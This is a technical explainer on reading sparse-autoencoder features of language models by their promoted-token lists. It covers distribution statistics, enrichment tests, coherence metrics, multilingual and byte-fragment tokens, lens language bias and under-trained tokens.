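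Filtering weights by effectiveness is still imperfect, because the most effective weights include some harmful ones. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of ranking connections in a toy model like that of Olah and colleagues. A gradient-based method was best at recovering the connections known to be important, while a learned method was best at choosing which connections to keep for accurate predictions. Keeping only the connections chosen by the learned method gave a lower loss than the complete network, as expected if the discarded weights were interference.

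### The shape of the whole distribution

Ten tokens are a tiny part of a feature's effect on the vocabulary. A histogram of all the scores can reveal patterns that the top of the list hides, and three standard statistics describe its shape:

- The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread.
- Skewness measures asymmetry. It is 0 for a symmetric distribution, positive when the long tail is on the side of promoted tokens, and negative when it is on the side of suppressed ones.
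- Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when a few tokens lie far from the rest.

Skewness is the average of the cubed distances of the scores from their mean, measured in standard deviations, and kurtosis is the average of the fourth powers. The high powers make both sensitive to small groups of extreme scores. If 50 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens sit 10 standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise normal distribution, the skewness rises from 0 to about 0.8 and the kurtosis from 3 to about 10.7. If the scores instead form two equal normal humps centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the skewness is 0 and the kurtosis falls to about 1.7.

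If the scores for that many tokens were independent and normally distributed, their kurtosis would almost always be within 0.1 of 3. But the real scores of related tokens are correlated, so the random directions from the earlier comparison are a better reference here too.

In 2024, researchers used these statistics to sort the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, taking the category names from earlier work on neurons. Most histograms were roughly normal with a few outliers, and the outliers on the promoted side were often related words. The unusual histograms fell into three groups.

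Prediction features have positive skewness and promote a recognizable class of tokens, such as digits, words in capitals or verbs in one form. Features that promote very few tokens, such as closing brackets or closing quotation marks, had the most extreme kurtosis.

Suppression features have negative skewness and mainly push a set of tokens down. The bottom of a feature's token list is usually harder to interpret than the top, and few features have a clear theme at both ends.

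A partition feature's logit weights have a large standard deviation and low kurtosis, and their distribution often has two humps. These features divide the vocabulary roughly in half, typically by whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter. They are not clearly distinct from suppression features, some of which may be partition features that act in narrower contexts.

A top-ten list can mislead. Feature 89's list contained tokens made of a space and two capital letters, which suggests a feature for two-letter abbreviations. But when the researchers coloured the histogram by whether each token was all capitals, the all-capitals tokens as a group were shifted upwards. The feature also improved predictions before text in capitals that did not fit the two-letter pattern. It is better described as promoting capitals, with the two-letter tokens scoring highest. The top of feature 4467's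 list suggested nothing obvious, but a similar histogram showed that the feature promotes tokens that do not start with a space.

The 2024 work did not define exact boundaries between the groups or count the features in each. It covered one layer of one small model in detail, so its categories are more useful for describing features than for estimating how common each kind is.

### Testing a set of tokens

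Colouring a histogram requires a guess about what the feature promotes. Set enrichment tests many guesses automatically. The method comes from genetics, where researchers use it to check whether a known group of genes is unusually active in a tumour, for example.

The test ranks the vocabulary by the feature's scores and keeps a running total down the ranking. The total rises at every token in the chosen set and falls at every other token, with steps sized so that it ends at zero. The enrichment score is the total's value at its furthest point from zero. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a set of two, each member adds 1/2 and each of the other eight tokens subtracts 1/8. If the members rank first and third, the total goes to 0.5, 0.375 and then 0.875, which is close to the maximum of 1. If they rank fourth and eighth, the total gets no further than 0.375 from zero.

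The researchers applied this to the 5,000 most skewed features in the same layer of GPT-2 small, using sets such as the 2,775 tokens in capitals and the 1,691 made of digits. It confirmed the reading of feature 89 and found a feature that promotes verbs ending in "-ing". It also failed in instructive ways:

- The sets contained errors. An automatic grammar tool had labelled "Viking", "Ring" and "String" as "-ing" verbs, and the verb feature did not promote them.
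- Sets overlapped. One feature scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles, which are mostly the same words in English. Only pairs such as "began" and "begun" could show which of the two it promotes.
- A high score could have another cause. Feature 2896 scored highly for boys' names and not for girls' names, but it was not a feature for names. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", suppressed words related to women, and often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his".

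The test can also find only the sets that someone chose to include. The researchers looked for outliers without calculating how often such scores arise by chance. Testing 5,000 features against five sets makes 25,000 comparisons, so a cutoff that scores pass by chance 1% of the time would produce about 250 false discoveries.

Shuffling the tokens to estimate how often noise produces a high score would be too lenient, because it breaks up the clusters of similar tokens that can produce high scores by themselves. Running the same test on random directions keeps those clusters and gives a fairer threshold.

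### How many features have a coherent list

Liu and Deng put a number on coherence across whole dictionaries, with no need for token sets or a corpus. They began with 23 possible statistics and chose three that overlap only moderately. A feature counts as semantic if it passes all three:

- Spelling similarity. For each pair of tokens in the top ten, count the single-character edits that turn one into the other, divide by the longer token's length, and subtract from 1. "http" and "https" score 0.8. The average over all pairs must be high.
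- Vector similarity. The average cosine between the embeddings of the top ten must be high. This can catch related words with different spellings.
- Concentration. A softmax over the top 100 scores turns them into shares, and the entropy of those shares must be low. Entropy is 0 when one token has everything and about 4.6 when all 100 are equal.

None of these statistics has a natural gap between good and bad features, so for each model Liu and Deng set each statistic's cutoff at its median in a layer about two thirds of the way through. They then applied the same three cutoffs to every other layer.

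On average across layers, 24.0% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. In both Gemma models, the share was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features passed in the early layers, and the share climbed steadily to more than 50% in the last one.

The difference probably comes from tied embeddings. The researchers also tested the input side by comparing each feature's encoder with the token embeddings. In Llama, whose embeddings are untied, many early features passed this test, but almost none did after the first third of the model. Llama's early features recognize tokens, and its late features predict them. Gemma's embeddings are tied, so an early feature that only recognizes the word "ice" can have a coherent list of "promoted" tokens about ice. Coherent lists in the early layers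 of a tied model are therefore poor evidence that the features help predict those words.

To check the labels, the researchers showed the top five tokens of each sampled feature to a larger language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, and asked whether the tokens shared one meaning. Its answers matched the three criteria in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the model being studied and the side tested. But the sample contained only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three. Features that pass one or two are harder to judge, so agreement over a whole dictionary would probably be lower.

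### What the cutoffs do to the percentages

The figure of "about a quarter" depends heavily on the choice of the median as the cutoff, not just on the language model. At the layer used for calibration, half of the features pass each criterion by construction. There, 12.5% of features would pass all three criteria if the criteria were independent, and 50% would if they always agreed. The share can't exceed 50% at that layer, however clear the features are.

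Liu and Deng repeated the count with looser and stricter cutoffs. The table gives the average share of features that passed all three:

| Share passing each criterion at the calibration layer | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50.4% | 50.5% | 33.4% |
| 60% | 32.3% | 33.7% | 25.8% |
| 50% (their choice) | 24.0% | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| 25% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% |

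For Gemma, the share of features that pass can be anywhere from a tenth to a half, depending on which reasonable cutoff is chosen. The ranking of layers by this share depends much less on the cutoff. Across the whole range of cutoffs, its correlation with the original ranking was at least 0.95.

It is also risky to compare percentages across models, because each model has its own cutoffs. The entropy limit is 0.55 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.91 for Llama. Raising e to the power of an entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is about 1.7 at Gemma's limit and 18 at Llama's. To pass, a Gemma feature must therefore concentrate almost all of its effect on one or two tokens, while a Llama feature can spread its effect over many more.

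An absolute figure would need a baseline. Testing random directions against the same three cutoffs would provide one, by showing how many lists look coherent only because similar tokens have similar vectors. A share of 25% would be impressive if 2% of random directions passed, but would mean little if 20% did.

### Do coherent lists predict real effects?

Liu and Deng also tested whether features with coherent lists affect a running model's output. They sampled 100 passing features from each of eight layers in both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text on which it fires most strongly, cut the text off at that point, removed the feature, and measured how far the logit of its top promoted token moved. They compared each feature with one that failed all three criteria, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, and fired at the same position in the same text.

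Removing the coherent feature moved the logit by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the matched feature. The coherent feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. In Gemma, the effect was largest at layer 40, close to the output.

These results show that the top token on a coherent list is usually one that the feature affects. They are weaker evidence that coherent features matter more than others, because the pairs were matched on decoder vector length but not on activation, and the test used the text that most activates the coherent feature. If the coherent feature had an activation of 40 and its partner an activation of 2, the coherent feature would write a vector 20 times as long. The test also measured both features' effects on the coherent feature's top token, which nobody had predicted the other feature would change. A fairer comparison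 would match the activations and measure each feature's effect on its own top token.

A feature can also be useful when its list of promoted tokens is incoherent. Liu and Deng identified other features from how their decoder vectors interact with the next layer's attention. For the typical pair at every layer tested, removing a feature that appeared to steer where a position attends changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a matched feature. Such a feature can affect the prediction entirely through later layers, and its promoted-token list would then be noise.

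Direct-logit statistics might still help in choosing which features to steer a model with. Duan tested 300 features in each of four models. One measure of side effects was stability, which is how consistently a feature pushes the logits in the same direction across texts. Another was collateral, the number of later features whose activations moved by more than 0.05.

The overall size of a feature's direct effect on the logits was the best single predictor of collateral in Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B, with rank correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how closely the feature's decoder vector resembled its neighbours in the dictionary. Direct-logit statistics alone predicted almost nothing about collateral in GPT-2 small or Gemma-2-2B, with correlations of 0.06 and −0.04 on held-out features. They predicted stability better, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.43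 in the three smaller models.

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered with those features on new texts. In Pythia, the features chosen by direct-logit statistics alone had more consistent effects but no less collateral. They also had larger effects overall, which complicates the comparison. In Llama, the same selection method did not significantly improve consistency or collateral. With a Llama dictionary four times as large, it improved consistency but not collateral, so a rule for choosing features needs to be retested even when only the dictionary changes.

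## Reading lists that mix languages and scripts

A list of promoted tokens can look random to a reader who doesn't know the languages in it. A multilingual model's vocabulary contains words, word fragments and pieces of characters from dozens of languages. A concept may also have many tokens or none of its own, and one token may have several meanings.

### One concept, many vectors

Liu and Deng give the example of feature 7099 at layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, which promotes "your". Most of its top ten tokens are English forms, with and without a capital letter or a leading space. The others are Thai ของคุณ ("your"), Lithuanian jūsų ("your") and Korean 당신 ("you"). These three are the best evidence in the list that the feature tracks a meaning, though an English reader might dismiss them as noise. The Thai and Korean words share no letters with "your", so similar spelling cannot explain why they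 appear.

Each of these forms has its own unembedding vector, and the feature's decoder vector points partly towards all of them. The scores fall from 88.36 for the first token to 53.46 for the tenth, so the tenth gets about 60% of the first one's boost. Other features at the same layer mix languages less visibly. One promotes "perfect" and the Spanish "perfección", and another promotes "point" and "punkt", which means "point" in German and several other languages.

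Automatic tests of coherence can miss lists that mix scripts. Liu and Deng's spelling criterion gives two words with no characters in common a similarity of zero. A list of ten translations in ten different scripts would therefore average zero and almost certainly fail, however clear its meaning. Feature 7099 passed because it also promotes several spellings of the English word. Using spelling to count coherent features probably leaves out some of the most multilingual ones.

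### One vector, several senses

A word like "bug" poses the opposite problem, because it has one unembedding vector for both insects and software faults. If "bug" appears in a list of promoted tokens, only the other tokens in the list, such as "crash" or "beetle", suggest which sense the feature promotes.

He and colleagues separate the senses with their readout features, which split up the unembedding vector itself. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, approximates each unembedding vector as the average vector μ plus a few of these features, where zₜᵢ is the amount of feature i in token t and rₜ is the error:

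wₜ = μ + zₜ₁d₁ + zₜ₂d₂ + … + rₜ

For the logit difference between "bug" and "insect", μ cancels. With h as the normalized final state, readout feature i contributes:

cᵢ = (z_bug,ᵢ − z_insect,ᵢ) × (h · dᵢ)

The first factor depends only on the two tokens, and the second depends on the prompt. Suppose "bug" contains 2 units of a software feature and 2 of an insect feature, while "insect" contains 0 units of the software feature and 3 of the insect feature. If a prompt about programming gives dot products of 5 for the software feature and 0.5 for the insect feature, the software feature contributes (2 − 0) × 5 = 10 and the insect feature contributes (2 − 3) × 0.5 = −0.5.

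He and colleagues ran the real calculation on Qwen3.5-2B with the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a". "Bug" led "insect" by 20.37. The readout features accounted for 20.43 and the error for −0.06. The largest contributions came from features about software defects. In a prompt about insects, the insect features contributed more to the same token.

To test this more systematically, they used 20 ambiguous words in sentences labelled with the intended sense. For each sense, they chose the eight readout features that best separated it from the others in training sentences. In new sentences, the contributions of those features identified the right sense with 89.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 40.8% when the features were chosen using shuffled labels. A classifier that used the whole final state reached 95.8%, so a small number of contributions contained most of the available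 information about the sense.

### Decoding byte fragments

Some strange entries in a list are ordinary text that the software printed badly. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for a Cyrillic or Arabic letter, and three for most Chinese, Thai and Korean characters. A byte-level tokenizer starts with the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in its training text. Common English words usually become single tokens, while words in less common languages stay in pieces.

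Balanced training data does not remove the problem. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of text in five languages, but it still often broke Arabic words into small fragments that the first layers of their models had to put back together.

Many bytes have no printable form, so GPT-2's tokenizer and others modelled on it assign a visible character to every byte. Bytes that already have a visible character in the Latin-1 character set keep it. The other 68 get unusual letters such as Ģ, and a space becomes Ġ. If a dashboard prints these characters without converting them back, a Russian or Korean token looks like corrupted text.

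Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each feature of many published dictionaries, has an example in feature 61 at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. The first entry in its list of suppressed tokens is "ÑĢиÑĩ". The middle letter, и, is already ordinary Cyrillic, but the other two letters are still in their byte form. To decode them:

1. Replace each symbol with its byte. Ñ is byte 209, Ģ is 128 and ĩ is 135.
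2. Group the bytes into characters. Byte 209 begins a two-byte character, so the pairs are (209, 128) and (209, 135).
3. Compute each character's number as (first byte − 192) × 64 + (second byte − 128). This gives 1088 and 1095.
4. Look up the numbers in Unicode, the standard list of characters. Number 1088 is р and 1095 is ч.

The token is "рич", pronounced roughly "rich". It is a word fragment, and the same letters occur in Ричард ("Richard") and кричать ("to shout"). In practice, the tokenizer's own decoding function does all of this at once when given the token's ID. If the token holds only part of a character, the function returns a replacement symbol, and the token can't be interpreted until the next one completes the character.

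The same procedure decodes the page's other garbled entries:

| As printed | Decoded | Possible reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ñģи | си | a reflexive word in Bulgarian | 0.15 |
| лоÑĤ | лот | "lot" in Russian, or part of a longer word | 0.15 |
| íĥĦ | 탄 | a Korean syllable | 0.14 |
| меÑĤалли | металли | the start of "metallic" in Russian | −0.14 |
| ÑĢиÑĩ | рич | a fragment | −0.16 |

Once decoded, some of the promoted tokens appear to share a theme of reflexive words. They include "si" and "se", which are reflexive in Czech, and "си", which is "si" in Cyrillic and is reflexive in Bulgarian. But the list also contains "erville", "bote", "381" and "224", which have no obvious connection to the others.

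The scores give little reason to look for one. They fall from 0.18 to 0.14 over the ten promoted tokens, and the suppressed tokens are nearly symmetric, going from −0.16 to −0.13. The promoted scores drop by about 22%, compared with 40% for the "your" feature and about 15% for independent random scores over Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Feature 61's list is therefore close to what chance would produce, even though a few of its tokens are related.

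The page also has an automatic label describing the feature as responding to non-English words and parts of names. The page shows no texts on which the feature fires, so readers can't check the label there.

### Words and concepts without their own token

Even a correctly decoded list can show only the first token of a concept's name, because the unembedding has no vector for a phrase or for a word that takes several tokens. A feature for black holes might promote "black" and so look like a feature for colours.

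In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) show the same problem with the Jacobian lens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the model should first identify the object as a black hole. At layer 24, the lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be part of another phrase, such as "black coffee".

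Adding or averaging the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve this, because "hole black" would have the same sum. Gong and colleagues tested such shortcuts on 500 words that are single tokens in five models. They split each word in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port", and tried to identify the original word from the pieces. Averaging the two pieces' directions found the right word in 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model.

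Their own method, Concept Lens, found it in at least 98%. It puts the full phrase into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember a concept, followed by a neutral sentence about Paris. It takes the model's internal state during that sentence, subtracts what is usually there, and compares the resulting vector with the state being studied. When the concept is unknown, the method first has the model complete promising first tokens into candidate phrases.

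Generating those candidates was the weak step. On 2,400 prompts with a hidden intermediate concept, the method placed the right concept in its top ten for 23% to 62% of prompts, depending on the model and the lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the range rose to 80–99%. A first token such as "black" is therefore useful evidence, but establishing which phrase it belongs to requires a further test.

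### Features that several languages share

Translations could appear together on a list just because their unembedding vectors are similar. But there is also evidence that models use the same features to process different languages.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. For each of 23 languages, they trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, from the model's internal state. They then found the 32 sparse autoencoder features that most influenced each classifier. Up to half of these were shared across languages, and one feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

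A feature counted as multilingual if it was influential in as few as two languages. This is a loose criterion, but a stricter one had nearly the same effect. In Llama-3-8B, removing all the multilingual features reduced the classifiers' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance, and removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%. This shows that the classifiers depended on shared features, though the model may also use other information.

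Anthropic found a similar pattern when it asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and led to a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

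In the last step, the shared features for "large" had stronger direct connections to English words, while output in other languages depended more on additional language-specific features. A shared feature's promoted-token list can therefore be mostly English even though the feature is equally active on French or Chinese text.

Harrasse and colleagues tested whether this sharing depends on English. They trained small models on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the data, and scored each feature on how evenly it fired across languages. The scale runs from 0 (fires in only one language) to 1 (fires equally in all five). In the 12-layer models, average scores peaked in the middle layers. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same pattern, so the shared middle layers do not require English. A four-layer model did not show this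 pattern.

In the late layers, some features fired on 50% to 100% of tokens in one language. When the researchers switched off these features for one language and added those of another, words in the new language moved up the ranking of predictions, but the right word usually came first only after further changes.

Evidence conflicts on whether a few features control the output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that broad changes to a model's internal state switched 76% to 97% of outputs to English. Changing only the few sparse features most associated with the switch left the share of English at its normal level of 0% to 5%. Differences in layer, dictionary or model might explain the disagreement. Even so, a feature whose token list is clearly French may not control whether the model answers in French.

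The division into shared middle layers and language-specific outer layers is also only a tendency. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies reported language-specific features in the first and last layers, but the answer in its full title is "Everywhere".

### A shared feature can fail in another script

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so researchers can change the spelling of a sentence without changing its meaning. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to test sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B with 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. The test measured the overlap between two versions of a sentence by dividing the number of features active at the end of both by the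 number active at the end of either.

Changing only the script left an average overlap of 0.73. Rewording an English sentence gave 0.63, and switching between Serbian and Russian in the same script gave 0.50. An English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, which share only their meaning, still overlapped by 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Tokenization does not seem to explain the effect of script. An earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026), found almost no correlation between the difference in token counts of the two Serbian versions and their feature overlap (r = 0.055).

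The overlap of whole sets can hide failures of single features. Karne selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, and whose automatic labels described a topic, and then checked whether they also fired on the Serbian versions. The table shows how often they did not:

| Layer | English, reworded | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|
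| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In deeper layers, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. At layer 53, they failed to fire on Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script. A layer 40 feature labeled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian.

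The gap between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated, because Karne selected features that were already known to fire on the English originals. This does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since Karne used neither to select features. Karne suggests that the cause is training data. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages, and Cyrillic is the less common of its two scripts online. A missing feature does not prove that the model has lost the meaning, because a more general feature may have fired instead.

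The same answer to the same question can therefore have different contributors in different scripts. A label such as "Olympic athletes" does not show where the feature stops working.

### Does the model think in English?

A model's middle layers can favour English tokens while it reads and writes another language, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model thinks in English. The best-known evidence for the pattern comes from *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of older models whose training text was about 90% English.

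Each prompt had one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the first 40 of the largest model's 80 layers, the lens showed neither the English word "flower" nor the Chinese 花. English then dominated until about layer 70, when Chinese replaced it.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words because English dominated the training data. They did not conclude that the model translates into English and back. They also measured how much of the internal state pointed towards any output tokens. This share was low throughout the English phase and rose only when Chinese replaced English, so most of the state in the English phase held information that the lens could not show.

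Tokenization also affected the result. When the task was to repeat a word, Chinese rose together with English, while English rose first for the other languages tested. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. A lens that ranks single tokens is at a disadvantage with words split into several tokens.

Later lenses may also introduce English through the texts used to fit them. To fit a Jacobian lens, researchers estimate the average effect of the remaining layers over a collection of texts. To test whether the language of those texts matters, He et al. fitted one lens on English and another on Chinese, then applied both to the same internal states. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens ranked "London" first and the Chinese lens ranked 伦敦 ("London") first.

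In Ministral-3-8B, they repeated each fit with new texts in the same language, to see how much disagreement came from the choice of texts alone. They used 80 prompts and compared the top tokens. With Sparse Readout Prism, they also compared the dominant readout feature, meaning the one with the largest contribution to each lens's top token, whether positive or negative:

| Layer | Different top token, English vs Chinese lens | Different top token, same-language lenses | Same dominant feature, English vs Chinese lens |
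|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 100% | 8–10% | 44–45% |
| 26 | 85% | 1–6% | 76–78% |
| 28 | 66–70% | 1–2% | 76% |
| 31 | 64–65% | 4–5% | 66–69% |

At layer 22, the English and Chinese lenses never gave the same top token, while lenses fitted on the same language almost always did. The internal states were identical, so the difference must come from the lenses. For 39 of the 80 prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, the most common script across layers was Latin with the English lens and Chinese with the Chinese lens. Someone using only one lens could have drawn either conclusion about the model's "language of thought", depending on which lens they used.

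The readout features show that the lenses often gave the same content in different words, as with "London" and 伦敦. Agreement reached 78% at layer 26, but at layer 22, where the top tokens differed for every prompt, the dominant feature matched in fewer than half of the cases. Translation therefore explains only some of the difference between the lenses.

The overlap is still far from accidental. He and colleagues compared the full sets of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the proportions are identical. The average was at least 0.98 between two lenses in the same language, about 0.70 between English and Chinese lenses, and below 0.10 between different concepts from the same type of task.

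These lenses used only 100 texts each, while the original recipe for the Jacobian lens uses about 1,000. With 300 texts, the top tokens in Qwen3.5-9B differed about as often as before, but the clean split into Latin and Chinese script became less common. The fitting method also affects the top tokens. At layer 21, a Jacobian lens and another type of fitted lens, both based on English texts, had different top tokens for 92% of prompts.

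None of this overturns what Wendler and colleagues observed, because the plain logit lens is not fitted to any texts. Neither is a feature's list of promoted tokens, which comes directly from the weights. But both methods can rank English tokens highest simply because a shared concept lies closer to the English vectors. English tokens from any of these methods are evidence about which words a state or feature would favour if the model had to produce a word at that point, but they do not establish that the model has translated anything into English.

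### Practical steps

Before judging a mixed list as noise, or drawing conclusions about language from it:

1. Decode every token from its ID, and set aside those that contain only part of a character.
2. Translate the words, and write out other scripts in Latin letters to reveal matches such as "si" and "си". Try to complete fragments into words. Some tokens belong to several languages, as "an" does to English, French and German, so don't assign a language based on one token.
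3. Group capitalized, spaced and translated forms of the same word, and check whether the group scores higher than it would for a random direction.
4. When attributing a prediction, calculate the feature's contribution to the whole group or the whole word.

For step 4, it would be wrong to add up a feature's contributions to all the forms of a word, because the total would grow with the number of forms. What adds up is their probabilities. The feature's contribution to the logarithm of that total is approximately a weighted average, where qₜ is token t's share of the group's probability:

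c_group ≈ Σ qₜ × cₜ

Suppose " your" has 90% of the group's probability, "Your" 8% and "당신" 2%, and a feature adds 4, 3 and 2.5 to their logits. The feature contributes about 0.9 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 + 0.02 × 2.5 = 3.89 to the group. Subtracting the three contributions from the logits and recalculating gives 3.81, so the approximation is close. To compare two concepts, one can calculate this number for each group and subtract.

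If a word has several tokens, its log probability is the sum of each token's log probability given the tokens before it, so a feature's contributions must be summed over positions. At each position, the feature's contribution to the token's log probability is roughly its contribution to that token's logit minus the probability-weighted average of its contributions to all tokens' logits.

Suppose a tokenizer splits Лондон, the Russian name for London, into "Лон" and "дон", and the model gives "дон" a probability of 99% after "Лон". A feature that adds 3 to the logit of "дон" and nothing to other tokens contributes only 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03 to the logarithm of the word's probability. The second fragment is almost certain once the first is present, so most of the attribution belongs at the position that predicts "Лон".

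## Discounting rare and barely trained tokens

Some entries on a promoted-token list still look strange after decoding and translation. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has published logit contributions for directions inside GPT-2. One direction lowers the logits of "の魔", "Interstitial" and "Reviewer", along with ordinary words such as "cloth". It lowered the logit of "の魔" by 13.4 in a news sentence and by 11.0 in a line of code, though neither text was related to the token. Rare tokens often move together because training gives their unembedding vectors a shared direction.

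### Why unseen tokens share a direction

Training adjusts every token's unembedding vector at every position, including the vectors of tokens that don't occur there. With plain gradient descent, the adjustment is:

change in uₜ = −η × (pₜ − yₜ) × h

Here η is a small step size, h is the normalized final state, pₜ is the probability the model gave the token, and yₜ is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it did not. A token's vector therefore moves towards h when the token comes next and away from h the rest of the time.

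If a token never comes next in the training data, training only moves its unembedding vector away from the model's final states. Those states have a large part in common, so the vectors of all unseen tokens move in roughly the same direction. Most of this movement happens early in training, while the model still spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary. A vector's final length depends on its starting value and the training settings, so the vector may end up unusually long or short.

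Suppose the common part of the final states lies along the first of two axes. Two unseen tokens start at (0.1, 0.2) and (−0.1, −0.3), which point in almost opposite directions. If training pushes both 3 units down the first axis, they end at (−2.9, 0.2) and (−3.1, −0.3), where their cosine similarity is 0.99.

A feature for astronomy has the decoder vector (−0.3, 0.2), and "telescope" has the unembedding vector (0.5, 3). The feature's score for "telescope" is 0.45, but its scores for the unseen tokens are 0.91 and 0.87, so they come first on its list. If the decoder vector were (0.3, 0.2), the unseen tokens would score −0.83 and −0.99 and come last. A modest component along the shared direction is enough to fill either end of a list with rare tokens.

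### Finding under-trained tokens

These tokens attracted attention in 2023, when Rumbelow and Watkins found some that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp". According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), the embeddings of these tokens clustered near the average embedding of the whole vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights:

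1. Identify tokens that certainly never occurred in training, such as reserved placeholders.
2. Rank the vocabulary by how closely each output vector resembles theirs. In a model with untied embeddings, an unusually short input vector is another sign, because a token that never appears in the input gets no training there.
3. Ask the model to repeat each of the most suspicious 2% of tokens. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

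The method confirmed roughly 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained, depending on the model. In a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that would be about 130 to 1,300 tokens, enough to fill a top-ten list.

Many of these tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) trained a code tokenizer that created the token "HPFHIRConstants" from a single software project. Other tokens are left over from merging, such as "verride", which the tokenizer needs to build "override" but which rarely occurs alone.

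The kinds of tokens that look under-trained vary by model. Among the 2% of tokens that looked most under-trained in Qwen2.5 Coder, 93% were non-Latin words or characters. In StarCoder2, a code model with a smaller vocabulary, only 3% of the equivalent group were non-Latin, while 44% were whole or partial names of variables and functions.

Newer models still have trouble with many tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. The table shows five of them:

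| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens not repeated correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 3,058 | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 11,733 | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 10,049 | 7.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 16,884 | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 21,740 | 8.3% |

These counts are not comparable with those of Land and Bartolo, because Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary and required an exact match. Some failures also have causes other than the tokenizer, since the two Llama models use the same one and the smaller model failed on 1,684 more tokens. The newest models fail on a somewhat smaller share of their tokens than Mistral-7B, but on several times as many tokens in total. The total matters more for a top-ten list, because the list is drawn from the whole vocabulary.

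Better tokenizer design can reduce the number of under-trained tokens. Chizhov and colleagues did this substantially in small models by changing the merging rule to favour pairs of tokens found in many projects. *MUTANT* (2025) used the last 10% of a vocabulary for multi-word tokens instead of more word fragments. The resulting model had far fewer tokens resembling unused ones than a model with a conventional tokenizer of similar size.

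### What a boost to a rare token changes

A contribution of c multiplies a token's odds by exp(c) if the other logits stay the same. A contribution of +3 multiplies the odds by about 20, so a token with a probability of one in a hundred million rises to about two in ten million, and the prediction does not change. The token would need a contribution of about +13.8 to reach 1%. By comparison, a contribution of +0.5 raises a token from 30% to 41%.

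Even when a feature boosts many rare tokens at once, their combined probability stays small. If it adds 3 to the logits of 1,000 such tokens, that probability rises from 0.001% to about 0.02%.

The same +3 greatly reduces the loss at the few positions where the rare token does come next. The loss there is the negative logarithm of the token's probability, so it falls by almost 3, about as much as it would if the correct token's probability rose from 5% to nearly 100%. A feature that promotes a rare token may therefore be useful, but only if it fires where that token is likely to occur.

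### Neurons that follow token frequency

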